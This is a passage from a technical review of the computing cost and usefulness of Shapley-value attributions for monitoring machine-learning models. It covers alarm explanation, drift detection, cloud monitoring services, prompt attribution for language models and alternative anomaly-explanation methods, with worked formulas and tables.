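Let P be the number of predictions per explanation and t the average time per prediction, so that one processor explains an input in P × t. One fault often sets off several alarms at once. If n alarms arrive together and the operator needs every explanation within a deadline D, then alarm explanation is feasible on one processor when

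n × P × t ≤ D

Over longer periods, alarms must also arrive more slowly than the processor explains them, or the backlog will keep growing.

For tracking, let λ be the number of inputs per second and q the share of them that the operator explains. Then

processors needed = q × λ × P × t

Suppose an explanation takes 10,000 predictions at 0.1 milliseconds each, or one second in total. One processor can then explain a burst of 60 alarms within a one-minute deadline. For a stream of 100 inputs per second, explaining every input requires 100 processors, and explaining 1% of them requires one.

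Tracking attributions takes qP times as much computation as running the model, where q is the fraction of inputs explained and P is the number of predictions per explanation. In this example P is 10,000, so explaining 1% of inputs takes 100 times as much. This hardly matters for a model that uses 1% of one processor, since the explanations would need only one more processor, but it does for a model that already needs a room full of hardware.

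### The building-energy case

Idé and colleagues had an office building in India in mind when they judged Shapley values impractical for monitoring. A black-box model predicted the building's power use from 12 weather and calendar variables, and they had one month of hourly readings, or about 720. The ten professionals they interviewed wanted help diagnosing anomalies after the fact, so an explanation that arrived the next day would still have been useful.

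This experiment omitted Shapley values because the training data were unavailable, but computing time would not have been an obstacle. With 12 variables, each reading requires 12 × 2¹¹ = 24,576 marginal contributions, 46% of the number in the hour-long housing run. At the same speed, even exhaustive enumeration would take about 28 minutes per reading, so one laptop could keep up with hourly readings. Explaining every reading from the month would take two weeks, but only a few stood out as anomalies.

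For the accuracy used in the earlier examples, Hoeffding's bound requires permutation sampling to use 1,235 orders of the 12 variables, or 16,055 predictions per reading. At the two speeds estimated for the housing run, this would take 1.3 to 17 seconds per reading, or 16 minutes to 3.5 hours for the month.

These figures are based on the assumption that the building model is about as fast as the housing model. If it were ten times slower, sampling would still take less than three minutes per reading. Idé and colleagues also assume in their problem statement that predictions take little compute, and their method, likelihood compensation, depends on this. For the 24 readings of one day, it needs 24,000 predictions at each step of its search. About 16 steps take as many predictions as sampling would need to explain all 24 readings separately.

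The missing training data is a stronger objection. The month of readings could have served as background data instead, but if they all come from one calendar month, the month variable has the same value in every row. Replacing that value with one from the background would not change the prediction, so the variable's score would be zero however much the model depends on it. The weather scores would compare each hour only with the weather of that month.

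Such a comparison could still help the operators understand why a few days differed from the rest. One group of anomalies fell around 19 October, a national holiday. For this building, the lack of training data limited what the scores could be compared with, but computing time was not an obstacle.

### How long does it take to explain an alarm?

Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, measured explanation times for data-centre monitoring. In their simulation, temperature sensors report every 10 seconds, and a neural network uses recent readings to estimate the probability of an anomaly. KernelSHAP with 100 sampled coalitions took 31 milliseconds on average on a graphics processor, and 99% of runs took about 42 milliseconds or less.

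However, 100 coalitions are too few for this network, which has 160 inputs (20 time steps from each of eight sensor channels). The efficiency property fixes the sum of the scores, which leaves 159 unknowns, but 100 coalitions provide at most 100 equations. Infinitely many sets of scores fit those equations equally well, so the software has to add an assumption, such as that most scores are zero.

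When Rajkumar and colleagues ranked inputs by the resulting scores and masked up to eight of the highest-ranked in 50 windows, the anomaly probability fell by 0.085 on average (95% interval 0.027 to 0.141). A small sample can therefore find some influential inputs without giving reliable scores for all 160.

A more adequate sample would still finish before the next reading. With 100 evaluations per input, as in the OddSHAP benchmark, an explanation takes 16,000 coalition evaluations. The timed runs made about 100 coalition evaluations with 30 background windows each, or about 3,000 predictions, in 31 milliseconds. At that speed, 16,000 evaluations take about five seconds, half the interval between readings.

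An operator who only needs to know which sensor is responsible can treat each sensor's 20 readings as one variable. This leaves 256 coalitions, which take about 0.08 seconds in total to evaluate.

Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, found much longer times for card transactions with 24 variables. They ran a version of SHAP that treats the model as a black box, on a server with a graphics processor. The table gives seconds per explanation for four of their eight models.

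| Model | 600 background rows | 1,000 rows | 4,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.8 | 6.4 | 26.4 |
| Neural network | 6.3 | 11.1 | 33.8 |
| Random forest | 22.7 | 35.7 | 221.7 |
| Gradient boosting | 120.0 | 193.3 | 241.8 |

All of these are too slow for a customer waiting at a till. Fraud analysts have more time, since the server can explain the next case while they work on the current one. If the system flags 1,000 transactions a day, the explanations take 1.8 hours for the neural network with 600 rows and 33 hours for gradient boosting, so gradient boosting would need a second server.

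A bank that owns its models could avoid most of this computation, because TreeSHAP works for the random forest and the boosted trees, and Shapley values for the log-odds of a logistic regression have a closed form.

Psychoula and colleagues considered 600 rows one of the best compromises, partly because they judged the running time close to that of LIME. The times were close for the neural network, at 6.3 seconds against LIME's 4.4, but not for gradient boosting, at 120 seconds against 5.2.

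They also explained one transaction twice, first with only legitimate transactions as background and then with only fraudulent ones. The explanations changed more for the random forest, gradient boosting and the neural network than for simpler models. One transaction is weak evidence, but a fraud team does have to choose a background. Fraud makes up 3.49% of the data, so a random background of 600 rows contains only about 21 frauds, and the scores mostly describe how a transaction differs from legitimate ones.

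### Tracking needs less precision per input

Lundberg and colleagues simulated monitoring their hospital model, which predicts how long procedures will take. They trained it on one year of data and ran it on the next three. They attributed the model's squared error instead of its prediction, so a positive score means a variable made the prediction worse.

As a test, the researchers swapped the labels of two operating rooms, 6 and 13, in the last third of the data. The swap was not visible in the model's average error, but the score for room 6 changed abruptly. The scores also revealed two previously unknown problems. A temporary configuration fault in the hospital's record system had affected the general anaesthesia variable, and the atrial fibrillation variable had slowly become misleading as new technology and staffing changed how long those procedures took.

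One processor core can compute a day's TreeSHAP attributions in a few minutes. Three years of data contain roughly 110,000 procedures, or 100 a day. With 200 background rows, TreeSHAP needs at most about 109 million steps per procedure, or 11 billion a day.

A user without access to the trees could afford tracking too, because errors in individual scores largely cancel in an average. Suppose the monitor plots a variable's average score over n inputs a day, and draws K new orders for each input with a new background row for each order. Let τ² be the variance of the true scores across inputs, and σ² the average variance of a single observation for a given input. The standard error of the daily average is then

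√[ (τ² + σ²/K) / n ]

If σ² equals τ², using one order per input makes the standard error only 41% larger than with exact scores, and explaining twice as many inputs removes the difference. For the hospital model's 2,185 variables, one order per input requires about 219,000 predictions a day, which takes 22 seconds at 10,000 predictions a second.

This shortcut works for averages of signed scores but not for averages of absolute scores, because noise inflates them. If a variable's true score is always zero and its observations are +1 or −1 with equal probability, its average score over many inputs is close to zero, but its average absolute score is 1. The analyst must also draw a new background row each time, because errors from a shared background do not cancel.

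Attributing a model's error to its features requires the true outcome, which a hospital has as soon as a procedure ends. Google Cloud notes that in fraud detection, lending and online advertising, the true outcome may not be available for days, weeks or months. Until then, a monitor can only track attributions of the prediction.

### Detecting drift from attributions

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose a detector that needs no true outcomes:

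1. Compute Shapley scores for held-out inputs from the training period and for new inputs.
2. Train a classifier to tell from the scores which period an input came from.
3. Test the classifier on other inputs. If it does no better than guessing, the model is using its variables as before.
4. Otherwise, examine the classifier's coefficients to find the variables whose scores changed.

Monitoring Shapley scores can detect changes that don't appear in the distribution of any single input. In one simulation, the outcome depended on the product of two variables, and the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. Each variable kept the same distribution, so a standard test on 50,000 samples found no difference in either variable, but the same test found very strong evidence of a difference in their Shapley scores.

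Simpler checks often work nearly as well as attribution. In a 2025 thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan trained models on census data without one social group, then added a growing share of that group to the new inputs. The attribution detector's output had a correlation of 0.98 with that share, and a test on the inputs alone reached 0.99. On a synthetic task where the input test failed, the attribution detector scored 0.99, and a classifier that saw only the model's predictions scored 0.96.

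An operator with a slow black-box model could therefore run these simpler tests on every input and compute attributions only when one of them signals a change, to see which variables are involved. For example, when Mougan applied an income model trained on Californian data to Puerto Rico, place of birth was the main source of the difference.

No detector of this kind can detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes if the inputs stay the same, because the scores depend only on the model and its inputs, and neither has changed. If atrial fibrillation procedures become faster but the same kinds of patients arrive, only a method that uses the true durations can detect the change.

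### What do commercial monitoring services compute?

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers attribution monitoring based on KernelSHAP. *Schedule Feature Attribute Drift Monitoring Jobs* describes an hourly job that runs after a SHAP baseline has been created. According to *Parameters to Monitor Attribution Drift*, one row is enough for the background, and the job sets the number of samples based on the number of variables if the user does not specify it. The computation therefore does not require the full training data, but a single row gives fixed-baseline scores, which depend on the choice of row.

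The monitoring job checks for attribution drift by computing nDCG, a measure of how well two rankings agree (AWS, *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*). A ranking can stay the same while the scores change a great deal. In Mougan's census experiment, the correlation between a ranking measure of this kind and the share of the new group was only 0.37 for a logistic regression but 0.81 for a boosted tree ensemble.

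AWS also explains individual predictions as requests arrive. For this service, AWS's *ClarifyShapConfig* requires a baseline configuration and warns that the number of samples affects latency. According to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, AWS closed its model-monitoring service to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can keep using it.

According to Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift*, the monitoring service needs the training data, or explanations already computed from it, to detect differences in attributions between training and production, but not to detect changes in production over time. The attribution scores are still relative to a baseline, and Google Cloud warns that they might change significantly if the user switches baselines.

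Google Cloud's sampled Shapley method requires the user to choose from 1 to 50 orders. With 13 variables, 50 orders take about 700 predictions if each order uses a single baseline. Hoeffding's bound guarantees errors of at most 25% of the range r with 95% probability for 50 orders, compared with 5% for 1,251 orders. For a variable whose observations have a variance of 0.08, the standard error with 50 orders is 0.04 on the probability scale. This error is small enough for daily averages and for finding a dominant variable, but too large for ranking variables whose scores differ by a few percentage points.

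### What happens when the background goes out of date?

In a linear model, a feature's score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its distance from the background average. Suppose a building uses 2 kilowatts more for each extra degree outside, and the background comes from a season that averaged 15 degrees. When the average rises to 30, temperature gets a score of +30 kilowatts in a typical hour. If a faulty humidity reading adds 20 kilowatts to a prediction, humidity ranks second, behind a temperature that is normal for the season. With a current background, temperature would score about zero and humidity would rank first.

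In a model with interactions, an outdated background for one variable also changes the scores of others. For the model x2·x3 with independent background values, the score of x2 is

φ₂ = (x2 − μ₂) × (x3 + μ₃) / 2

At the input (1, 1), with both averages at 0.5, x2 scores 0.375. If μ₃ is 0.1 instead, x2's score falls to 0.275, even though its own value and average are the same.

Refreshing the background fixes the explanations of alarms but interferes with tracking. In the building example, the refresh lowers the temperature score of every later reading by 30 kilowatts, which a drift monitor would report as a sudden change. Refreshing the background continuously would keep the average score near zero and hide the drift. A monitoring system can use a fixed background for tracking and a recent one for alarms, but this requires computing two sets of scores for any input that needs both.

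Comparing the average logged prediction with the average prediction over the background rows can reveal an outdated background, but not when opposite changes cancel out. Mougan and colleagues give an example with the model x1 + x2. At first x1 ranges from 0 to 1 and x2 from 1 to 2, and then the two ranges swap. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but the average score of x1 rises from 0 to 1 and that of x2 falls from 0 to −1.

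### Language models

Background data is less of a problem with a large language model, because one can leave out part of a prompt by deleting it. Each coalition evaluation then takes one call to the model instead of one per background row, but every call is slow.

Suppose an operator wants to know which of 60 segments of a prompt led to a flagged answer. With 100 model passes per segment at 0.1 seconds each, the explanation takes 60 × 100 × 0.1 = 600 seconds, or ten minutes. If the hardware can process 20 prompts as quickly as one, this falls to 30 seconds. Explaining one in every 1,000 prompts would still take six times as much computation as running all 1,000 once.

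Measuring how likely the original answer is under a shortened prompt takes a single pass through the model. But if each evaluation has to generate a new answer and this takes ten seconds, 6,000 evaluations run sequentially take almost 17 hours. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the problem is worse for reasoning models, which generate a long chain of thought before answering.

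*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, a November 2026 paper on models that answer questions about images, also considers accurate estimates impractical because they can need thousands of passes per question. Researchers therefore divide the input into fewer parts or sample fewer coalitions. The table compares several designs, assuming 0.1 seconds per call.

| Parts of the prompt | Coalitions evaluated | Calls | Time |
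|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 32 | 3 seconds |
| 10 | All | 1,024 | 1.7 minutes |
| 10 | Only within windows of three neighbours | 64 | 6 seconds |
| 60 | 100 per part | 6,000 | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 200 in total | 200 | 20 seconds |

The five-part design comes from *Shapley in Context* (2026), which scores the risk disclosures of large US companies. The disclosures average 13.5 pages and are organized under five headings. Treating the text under each heading as one variable makes exact computation feasible, but the scores then cannot show which sentence mattered.

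Naudot and colleagues tested the window design on lists of 4 to 10 symptoms, from which a language model suggested a diagnosis. The design varies three neighbouring symptoms at a time and keeps all the others in the prompt. Its running time grew roughly linearly with the number of symptoms, while that of exact computation grew exponentially. But if a prompt states the same fact in its first and eighth parts, one copy is always present when the method removes the other, so both can receive a score of zero.

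Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same coalition can produce different answers. Storing the first answer for each coalition makes the scores add up, as Naudot and colleagues prove, but it treats one random answer as the model's fixed behaviour. Averaging several answers gives a better estimate but requires several times as many model calls.

The last design in the table, from *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), measures how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect a model's answers. It uses two evaluations per adjective for each question, which is far too few to explain one answer, but averaging over 285 questions was enough to detect the largest effects. This took 57,000 calls per model, and all the experiments on five models took about 1.4 million. An operator could do this once for each model and reuse the results when designing prompts, but the results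 would not explain a particular alarm.

Other methods reduce the work per evaluation. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) varies only the end of the prompt, so a system can reuse its processing of the shared beginning. The paper also gets good results with smaller models. Using a smaller model in place of the monitored one is riskier, because the scores would describe the smaller model instead of the one in use.

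*TokenShapley* (2025) precomputes and stores a numerical representation of the text before each token. At run time it looks up nearest neighbours in this store, so the computation can grow only linearly with text length. Its scores describe how those neighbours support an answer, not the effect of deleting text from the prompt.

### What do the shortcuts miss?

Batching, or running the model on many inputs at once, should come before shortcuts that skip part of the work because, unlike them, it loses no information. In the data-centre study by Rajkumar and colleagues, batching reduced the time for a gradient-based explanation from 2.6 seconds to 63 milliseconds, about 42-fold.

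Explaining only alarms requires the fewest explanations, but it cannot reveal a fault that never triggers an alarm. The swapped operating rooms were one such fault, because they did not noticeably change the model's overall error.

Grouping variables hides differences within a group and can change the scores of variables outside it. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if three components have all failed, and the baseline is no failures. When all three have failed, each scores 1/3. If the operator groups two of them, the group and the third component each score 1/2, raising the third component's score.

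Explaining a random sample of the stream works well for detecting gradual changes that affect many inputs, but it can easily miss rare faults. If ten of a day's 100,000 inputs are faulty and the monitor explains 1% of the inputs at random, there is a 90% chance that it explains none of the faulty ones.

Among possible shortcuts, Rajkumar and colleagues study reusing an earlier explanation in the most detail. Their program computes a new explanation when the anomaly score moves unusually far from its recent average, when the inputs change abruptly, or when the stored explanation is ten minutes old. On 48 hours of simulated temperature data, it recomputed 8% of the explanations. In a shorter timing test with more frequent updates, it reduced the average time per reading from 63 to 10 milliseconds.

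In the last part of the simulation, the program produced a new explanation during 12 of 13 fault periods, on average 34 seconds after the fault began. On public server data, a simplified version did so for 54 of 72 anomalies, compared with 38 for updates at regular intervals and 29 for updates at random times. A stored explanation can be wrong without warning, because the variables behind an anomaly can change while the score stays the same.

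Taking this risk saves little computation for a single stream. When a reading arrives every 10 seconds, a 63-millisecond explanation occupies the graphics processor less than 1% of the time, so one processor could compute a new explanation for every reading from about 150 streams.

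## Do Shapley values explain anomalies well enough to justify their cost?

Shapley values explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction, but an operator investigating an anomaly often wants to know why the prediction differs from what happened. In the building-energy case, the anomalies were hours when measured power use was far from the model's prediction. Shapley values help explain that gap when applied to its square, but not when applied to the gap itself. Other scores need less data or fewer predictions and are good enough for some monitoring tasks.

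### Why the observed outcome drops out

Let y be the observed outcome, so that the deviation to explain is f(x) − y. Since y is the same number whichever variables are absent, the value function for the deviation is v(S) − y. When variable i joins the coalition S, its marginal contribution is

[v(S ∪ {i}) − y] − [v(S) − y] = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

The outcome y cancels, so the scores are the same as those for the prediction alone. Idé and Abe prove this and call such scores "deviation-agnostic". They prove the same for integrated gradients and for LIME, where subtracting y only shifts the intercept of the fitted linear model.

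They illustrate the theorem with a wave-shaped model of two variables that predicts 0 at the input (0.5, 0). The observed outcome is +1 at point A and −1 at point B, so the deviations are opposite, but Shapley values give both points the same scores. With their uniform background, the average prediction is 0 for every coalition, so the exact scores are zero for both variables at both points. Any nonzero scores in their experiment came from using only 100 random background rows.

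The theorem doesn't affect monitors whose model outputs an anomaly score directly, such as the data-centre network or the fraud models, because there the operator wants to explain the score itself.

### Squared error brings the outcome back

The proof works because y enters the deviation only as a subtracted constant. In the squared error, y also multiplies the prediction:

(f − y)² = f² − 2yf + y²

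By additivity, the Shapley score of variable i for the squared error is

φᵢ(f²) − 2y × φᵢ(f)

This score depends on y unless φᵢ(f) is zero. The table applies the formula to the model 2·x1 + x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), where the prediction is 3, with the usual two background rows.

| Observed y | Deviation f − y | Scores for the deviation (x1, x2, x3) | Scores for the squared error (x1, x2, x3) |
|---|---|---|---|
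| 1 | 2 | 2, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.67, 0.42, 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 2, 0.25, 0.25 | −5.33, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 5 | −2 | 2, 0.25, 0.25 | −13.33, −1.58, −1.58 |

A positive score in the last column means the variable made the error larger. When the outcome is 1, all three variables push the prediction too high. When it is 5, they all move the prediction in the right direction but not far enough, so none of them has a positive score even though some error remains.

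Squared error doesn't separate every pair of anomalies. Points A and B still tie, because φᵢ(f) is zero for both variables there.

Attributing the squared error takes no extra predictions, since a program can compute the error from the predictions it already has. The hospital monitoring experiment used attributions of this kind. Idé and Abe's own anomaly score is the squared error divided by twice the noise variance, plus a constant. If the variance stays fixed, the Shapley values of that score also depend on y.

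### Likelihood compensation

Idé and Abe's alternative, likelihood compensation, looks for a small change to the input that would make the observed outcome likely. It finds the corrections δ that minimise

[y − f(x + δ)]² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) × Σ δᵢ² + ν × Σ |δᵢ|

The first term measures how poorly the corrected prediction fits the outcome, assuming Gaussian noise with variance σ². The other two penalise large corrections, and the last also sets small ones to exactly zero. Each δᵢ is the score of variable i. In the Boston Housing data, one district had a negative score for the average number of rooms, meaning it had slightly too many rooms for its low price.

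The method distinguishes points A and B, moving x1 down for A and up for B. The paper's printed formula, 2·cos(πx1)·sin(πx2), doesn't fit this result, because it gives 0 for every x1 when x2 is 0. If the sine were a cosine, x1 would move from 1/2 to 1/3 for A and to 2/3 for B, as described.

Likelihood compensation works in the doubly black-box setting, but it needs the observed outcome. The user must also choose ν by hand and either estimate σ² from some test data with outcomes or set it from prior knowledge.

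Even a lighter version of the method isn't necessarily faster than sampling. Idé and Abe estimated the slope from ten small changes per variable instead of 1,000 random points, which takes 121 predictions per step for the 12 building variables. A search of 100 steps would take 12,100 predictions per reading, compared with 16,055 for permutation sampling.

Likelihood compensation also has a blind spot of its own. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and a negligible ν, the solution is

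δᵢ = βᵢ × (y − f(x)) / (Σ βⱼ² + λσ²)

The method uses the input's values only through the prediction, so it cannot identify which reading is unusual. The table shows two anomalies for the model 2·x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ is negligible. In the first, the sensor for x2 reads 5 too high. In the second, both readings are normal but the outcome is unusually low.

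| Anomaly | Input | Prediction | Outcome | Shapley, prediction | Shapley, squared error | Likelihood compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | (0, 5) | 5 | 0 | 0, 5 | −4, 24 | −2, −1 |
| Unusual outcome | (0, 0) | 0 | −5 | 0, 0 | −4, −1 | −2, −1 |

Likelihood compensation gives the same result in both cases and assigns most of the correction to x1, which is working normally. Ordinary Shapley values identify the faulty sensor, although they don't depend on the outcome. The squared-error scores also identify it, and in the second case they show that neither reading increased the error.

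Likelihood compensation assigns corrections to the inputs even when the instrument that measures the outcome is broken. Idé and Abe consider attribution ill-posed for any method when the error in the measured outcome is that large.

### What it found in the building

The month of building data contained two conspicuous anomalies, on 2 October and on 18–20 October. Idé and colleagues computed one set of corrections for each day from its 24 hourly readings. Around Thursday 19 October, the largest corrections were to the time of day and to the indicators for Saturday and Sunday, meaning that power use on those days looked more like weekend use.

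Both the 2nd and the 19th were national holidays in India, and many employees were away on and around the 19th. The model lacked full calendar information, so Idé and colleagues concluded that the likely cause was a limitation of the model rather than a fault in the building. LIME and the Z-score showed little beyond weekly patterns and changes in the weather.

This explanation is useful, but there is little evidence for the method. Its developers at IBM evaluated it themselves, and IBM now sells it as part of a software product. The developers report that the professionals they worked with highly appreciated such insights, but give no measurements. Checking the anomalous dates against an Indian calendar would also have revealed the holidays.

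Shapley values of the squared error, which the experiment did not include, might have pointed to the same variables. Replacing a holiday's weekday indicators with those of a weekend should bring the prediction closer to the outcome, so the weekday indicators should get positive scores.

Idé and Abe compared the methods on the five most anomalous inputs from each of three public data sets. For each input, they calculated what share of the top quarter of variables under likelihood compensation also ranked in the top quarter under another method. This share averaged 67–80% for Shapley values and 20–30% for the Z-score. These figures measure only agreement, because the true causes of the anomalies are unknown. Still, they suggest that ignoring the outcome often makes little difference to which variables rank highest. It has more effect on the signs of the scores, which conflicted for 14–35% of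 variables.

### Do integrated gradients save predictions?

Idé and Abe suggest using expected integrated gradients to approximate Shapley values when there are many variables. They expand both scores as power series around the input and show that the first two orders of terms are identical:

average of Δᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ − ½ × Σ over k of (average of ΔᵢΔₖ) × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xₖ

Here Δᵢ is the difference between the input and a background row in variable i. The two methods therefore agree exactly for any model with no terms above the second degree, including 2·x1 + x2·x3. They can differ when a model has higher-degree terms. For the model x1²·x2, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values are 1/2 each, but the integrated gradients are 2/3 for x1 and 1/3 for x2.

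The substitution can increase the number of predictions for a user who can only query the model. Idé and Abe divided each line from a background row to the input into 100 intervals and estimated the slope at each point with ten small changes per variable. With 13 variables and 100 background rows, that takes about 1.3 million predictions, more than the 819,200 needed to compute exact Shapley values. Using one random point on each line and one small change per variable would take only 14 predictions per row, the same as one order in permutation sampling.

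Integrated gradients save time mainly for neural networks whose internals are available, because a single backward pass computes the slopes for all the variables. They work poorly for random forests because the predictions change in jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Idé and Abe worked around this on the housing data by using steps of about one standard deviation, which smooths the model being explained.

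### Is one coalition enough?

Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, ask whether evaluating a single coalition could replace the full Shapley calculation. They define the value v(S) of a coalition of sensors S as the logarithm of how many times more probable its readings are under an anomaly than under normal operation. To decide whether sensor i is anomalous, one can apply a threshold to either its Shapley value or v(i), the value of the coalition containing only that sensor.

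If the sensors are independent, the two tests are identical. The probabilities of independent readings multiply, so their logarithms add, and sensor i adds v(i) to every coalition it joins. Its Shapley value is therefore v(i), and evaluating larger coalitions adds no information.

The tests differ when the sensors are correlated. Fang and Blum consider two sensors with Gaussian readings and correlation ρ, where an anomaly can only add a constant to the first sensor's reading. The second sensor helps indicate what the first should have read, but carries no evidence of an anomaly on its own. Therefore v(2) = 0, and the Shapley value of the first sensor is the average of v(1) and v(1, 2).

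Fang and Blum state that the Shapley test is better when ρ is close to 1 and worse when ρ is close to −1, but the second claim is wrong. Reversing the sign of every reading from sensor 2 turns a correlation of −0.8 into 0.8 without changing the information in the data, so each test must have the same error in both cases. Their proof assumes that a coefficient is positive, but that coefficient has the same sign as ρ.

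Their simulations also report an error rate for Shapley values that is too low to be possible. For an anomaly of 1.5 and a noise standard deviation of 2, they give 0.17 at ρ = 0.8, but no test could get below 0.27. All three statistics are linear in the readings, so we can calculate their error rates directly. The table gives these rates for the same anomaly, assuming it is present half the time.

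| Correlation ρ | Error using v(1) | Error using the Shapley value | Error using v(1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| ±0.5 | 0.354 | 0.337 | 0.333 |
| ±0.8 | 0.354 | 0.278 | 0.266 |
| ±0.9 | 0.354 | 0.207 | 0.195 |

The Shapley test beats v(1) at every nonzero correlation, but v(1, 2), which is also a single coalition, beats both. Using v(1, 2) works here because only the first sensor can be faulty. If either sensor could be faulty, a high v(1, 2) wouldn't show which one was.

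For an ordinary prediction model, the equivalent of v(i) is the change in the average prediction when one variable becomes known. In the three-variable example, this gives x2 a score of 0, because x2 matters only in combination with x3. SHEP, the fault-diagnosis score from Chen and colleagues, averages that change with the effect of removing the variable from the full input. For x2, the average of 0 and 0.5 is 0.25, the exact Shapley value. SHEP is exact whenever no interaction involves more than two variables. But for x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) with an all-zeros baseline, it gives each variable 1/2, so the scores add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

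On vibration signals divided into 335 frequency bands, SHEP took 11.6 seconds per sample. Permutation sampling took 61.3 seconds with five orders, each run forwards and backwards. But a single order and its reverse would take about as long as SHEP and give exact Shapley values in the same cases, and the scores would always sum to the difference between the model's output for the sample and its baseline output.

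### Logic-based explanations of network alerts

A logic-based explanation lists variables instead of scoring them. The values of the listed variables guarantee the model's prediction whatever values the others take, and the list is minimal if removing any variable breaks the guarantee. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) compares TreeSHAP with VoTE-XAI, which finds minimal lists for tree ensembles. VoTE-XAI starts with all the variables and tries to drop each in turn, keeping only those needed for the guarantee.

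They trained boosted trees on three data sets of attacks on 5G networks and timed 1,200 correctly detected attacks from each. The table gives the average time per alert and, for a smaller sample, how many variables had a positive Shapley score and how many were in one minimal explanation.

| Data set | M | TreeSHAP time | VoTE-XAI time | Variables with positive scores | Variables in a minimal explanation |
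|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 92 | 0.032 s | 0.002 s | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA | 478 | 0.034 s | 0.0017 s | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP | 83 | 0.030 s | 0.001 s | 16–20 | 4–6 |

VoTE-XAI was 16 to 30 times faster than TreeSHAP, but TreeSHAP would still explain 1,000 alerts in about half a minute. An alert can also have hundreds of minimal explanations, and finding them all takes much longer, up to 9 seconds per alert on 5G-NIDD and about 17 hours per attack type on the 478-variable data. The explanations differ in length partly because the counting rule includes every variable with a positive Shapley score, however small.

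Some variables appeared in over 80% of the minimal explanations but had Shapley scores near zero. Both results can be correct. Suppose a model raises an alert when x1 = 1, unless x2 = 1. In the background data, x1 is always 0 and x2 is 1 in only one row in 1,000. For an alert with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the minimal explanation must include x2, because changing it would cancel the alert. The Shapley score of x2 is only 0.0005, because replacing x2 with a background value almost never changes the model's output.

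VoTE-XAI needs access to the trees, so it is no help to a user who can only query the model.

### Which monitoring tasks need Shapley values?

Shapley values are most useful for tracking changes over time, because they add up. If the average prediction rises by 40 kilowatts from one month to the next and the background stays fixed, the changes in the variables' average scores sum to 40 kilowatts. Neither corrections to the inputs nor lists of variables can divide up a change this way. Squared-error scores also add up, but their starting value, the average squared error when no variable is known, depends on the observed outcomes, so a monitor has to track it separately.

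Tracking also requires scores that are comparable across inputs. Shapley scores are in the units of the model's output, so an operator can average them over thousands of readings or compare weekday scores with weekend scores. Likelihood compensation scores are in the units of each input, or in standard deviations if the user has standardised the data.

How a method credits interactions matters when the size of a score has consequences, such as when a company divides the cost of a breakdown among several causes. If a pump fails only when pressure and temperature are both high, removing one variable at a time would assign the full cost to each, while Shapley values would split it equally between them.

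An engineer who only needs to know which sensor to inspect first can often use a simpler score. Removing one variable at a time would identify both pressure and temperature, though it would attribute the wrong amounts to them. But it would miss redundant causes, as in the 1 OR 1 example. It also saves little computation for a model as small as the one in the housing example. With all 405 training rows as background, it takes 5,266 predictions, about half the 10,530 needed for Shapley values from reversed pairs of orders.
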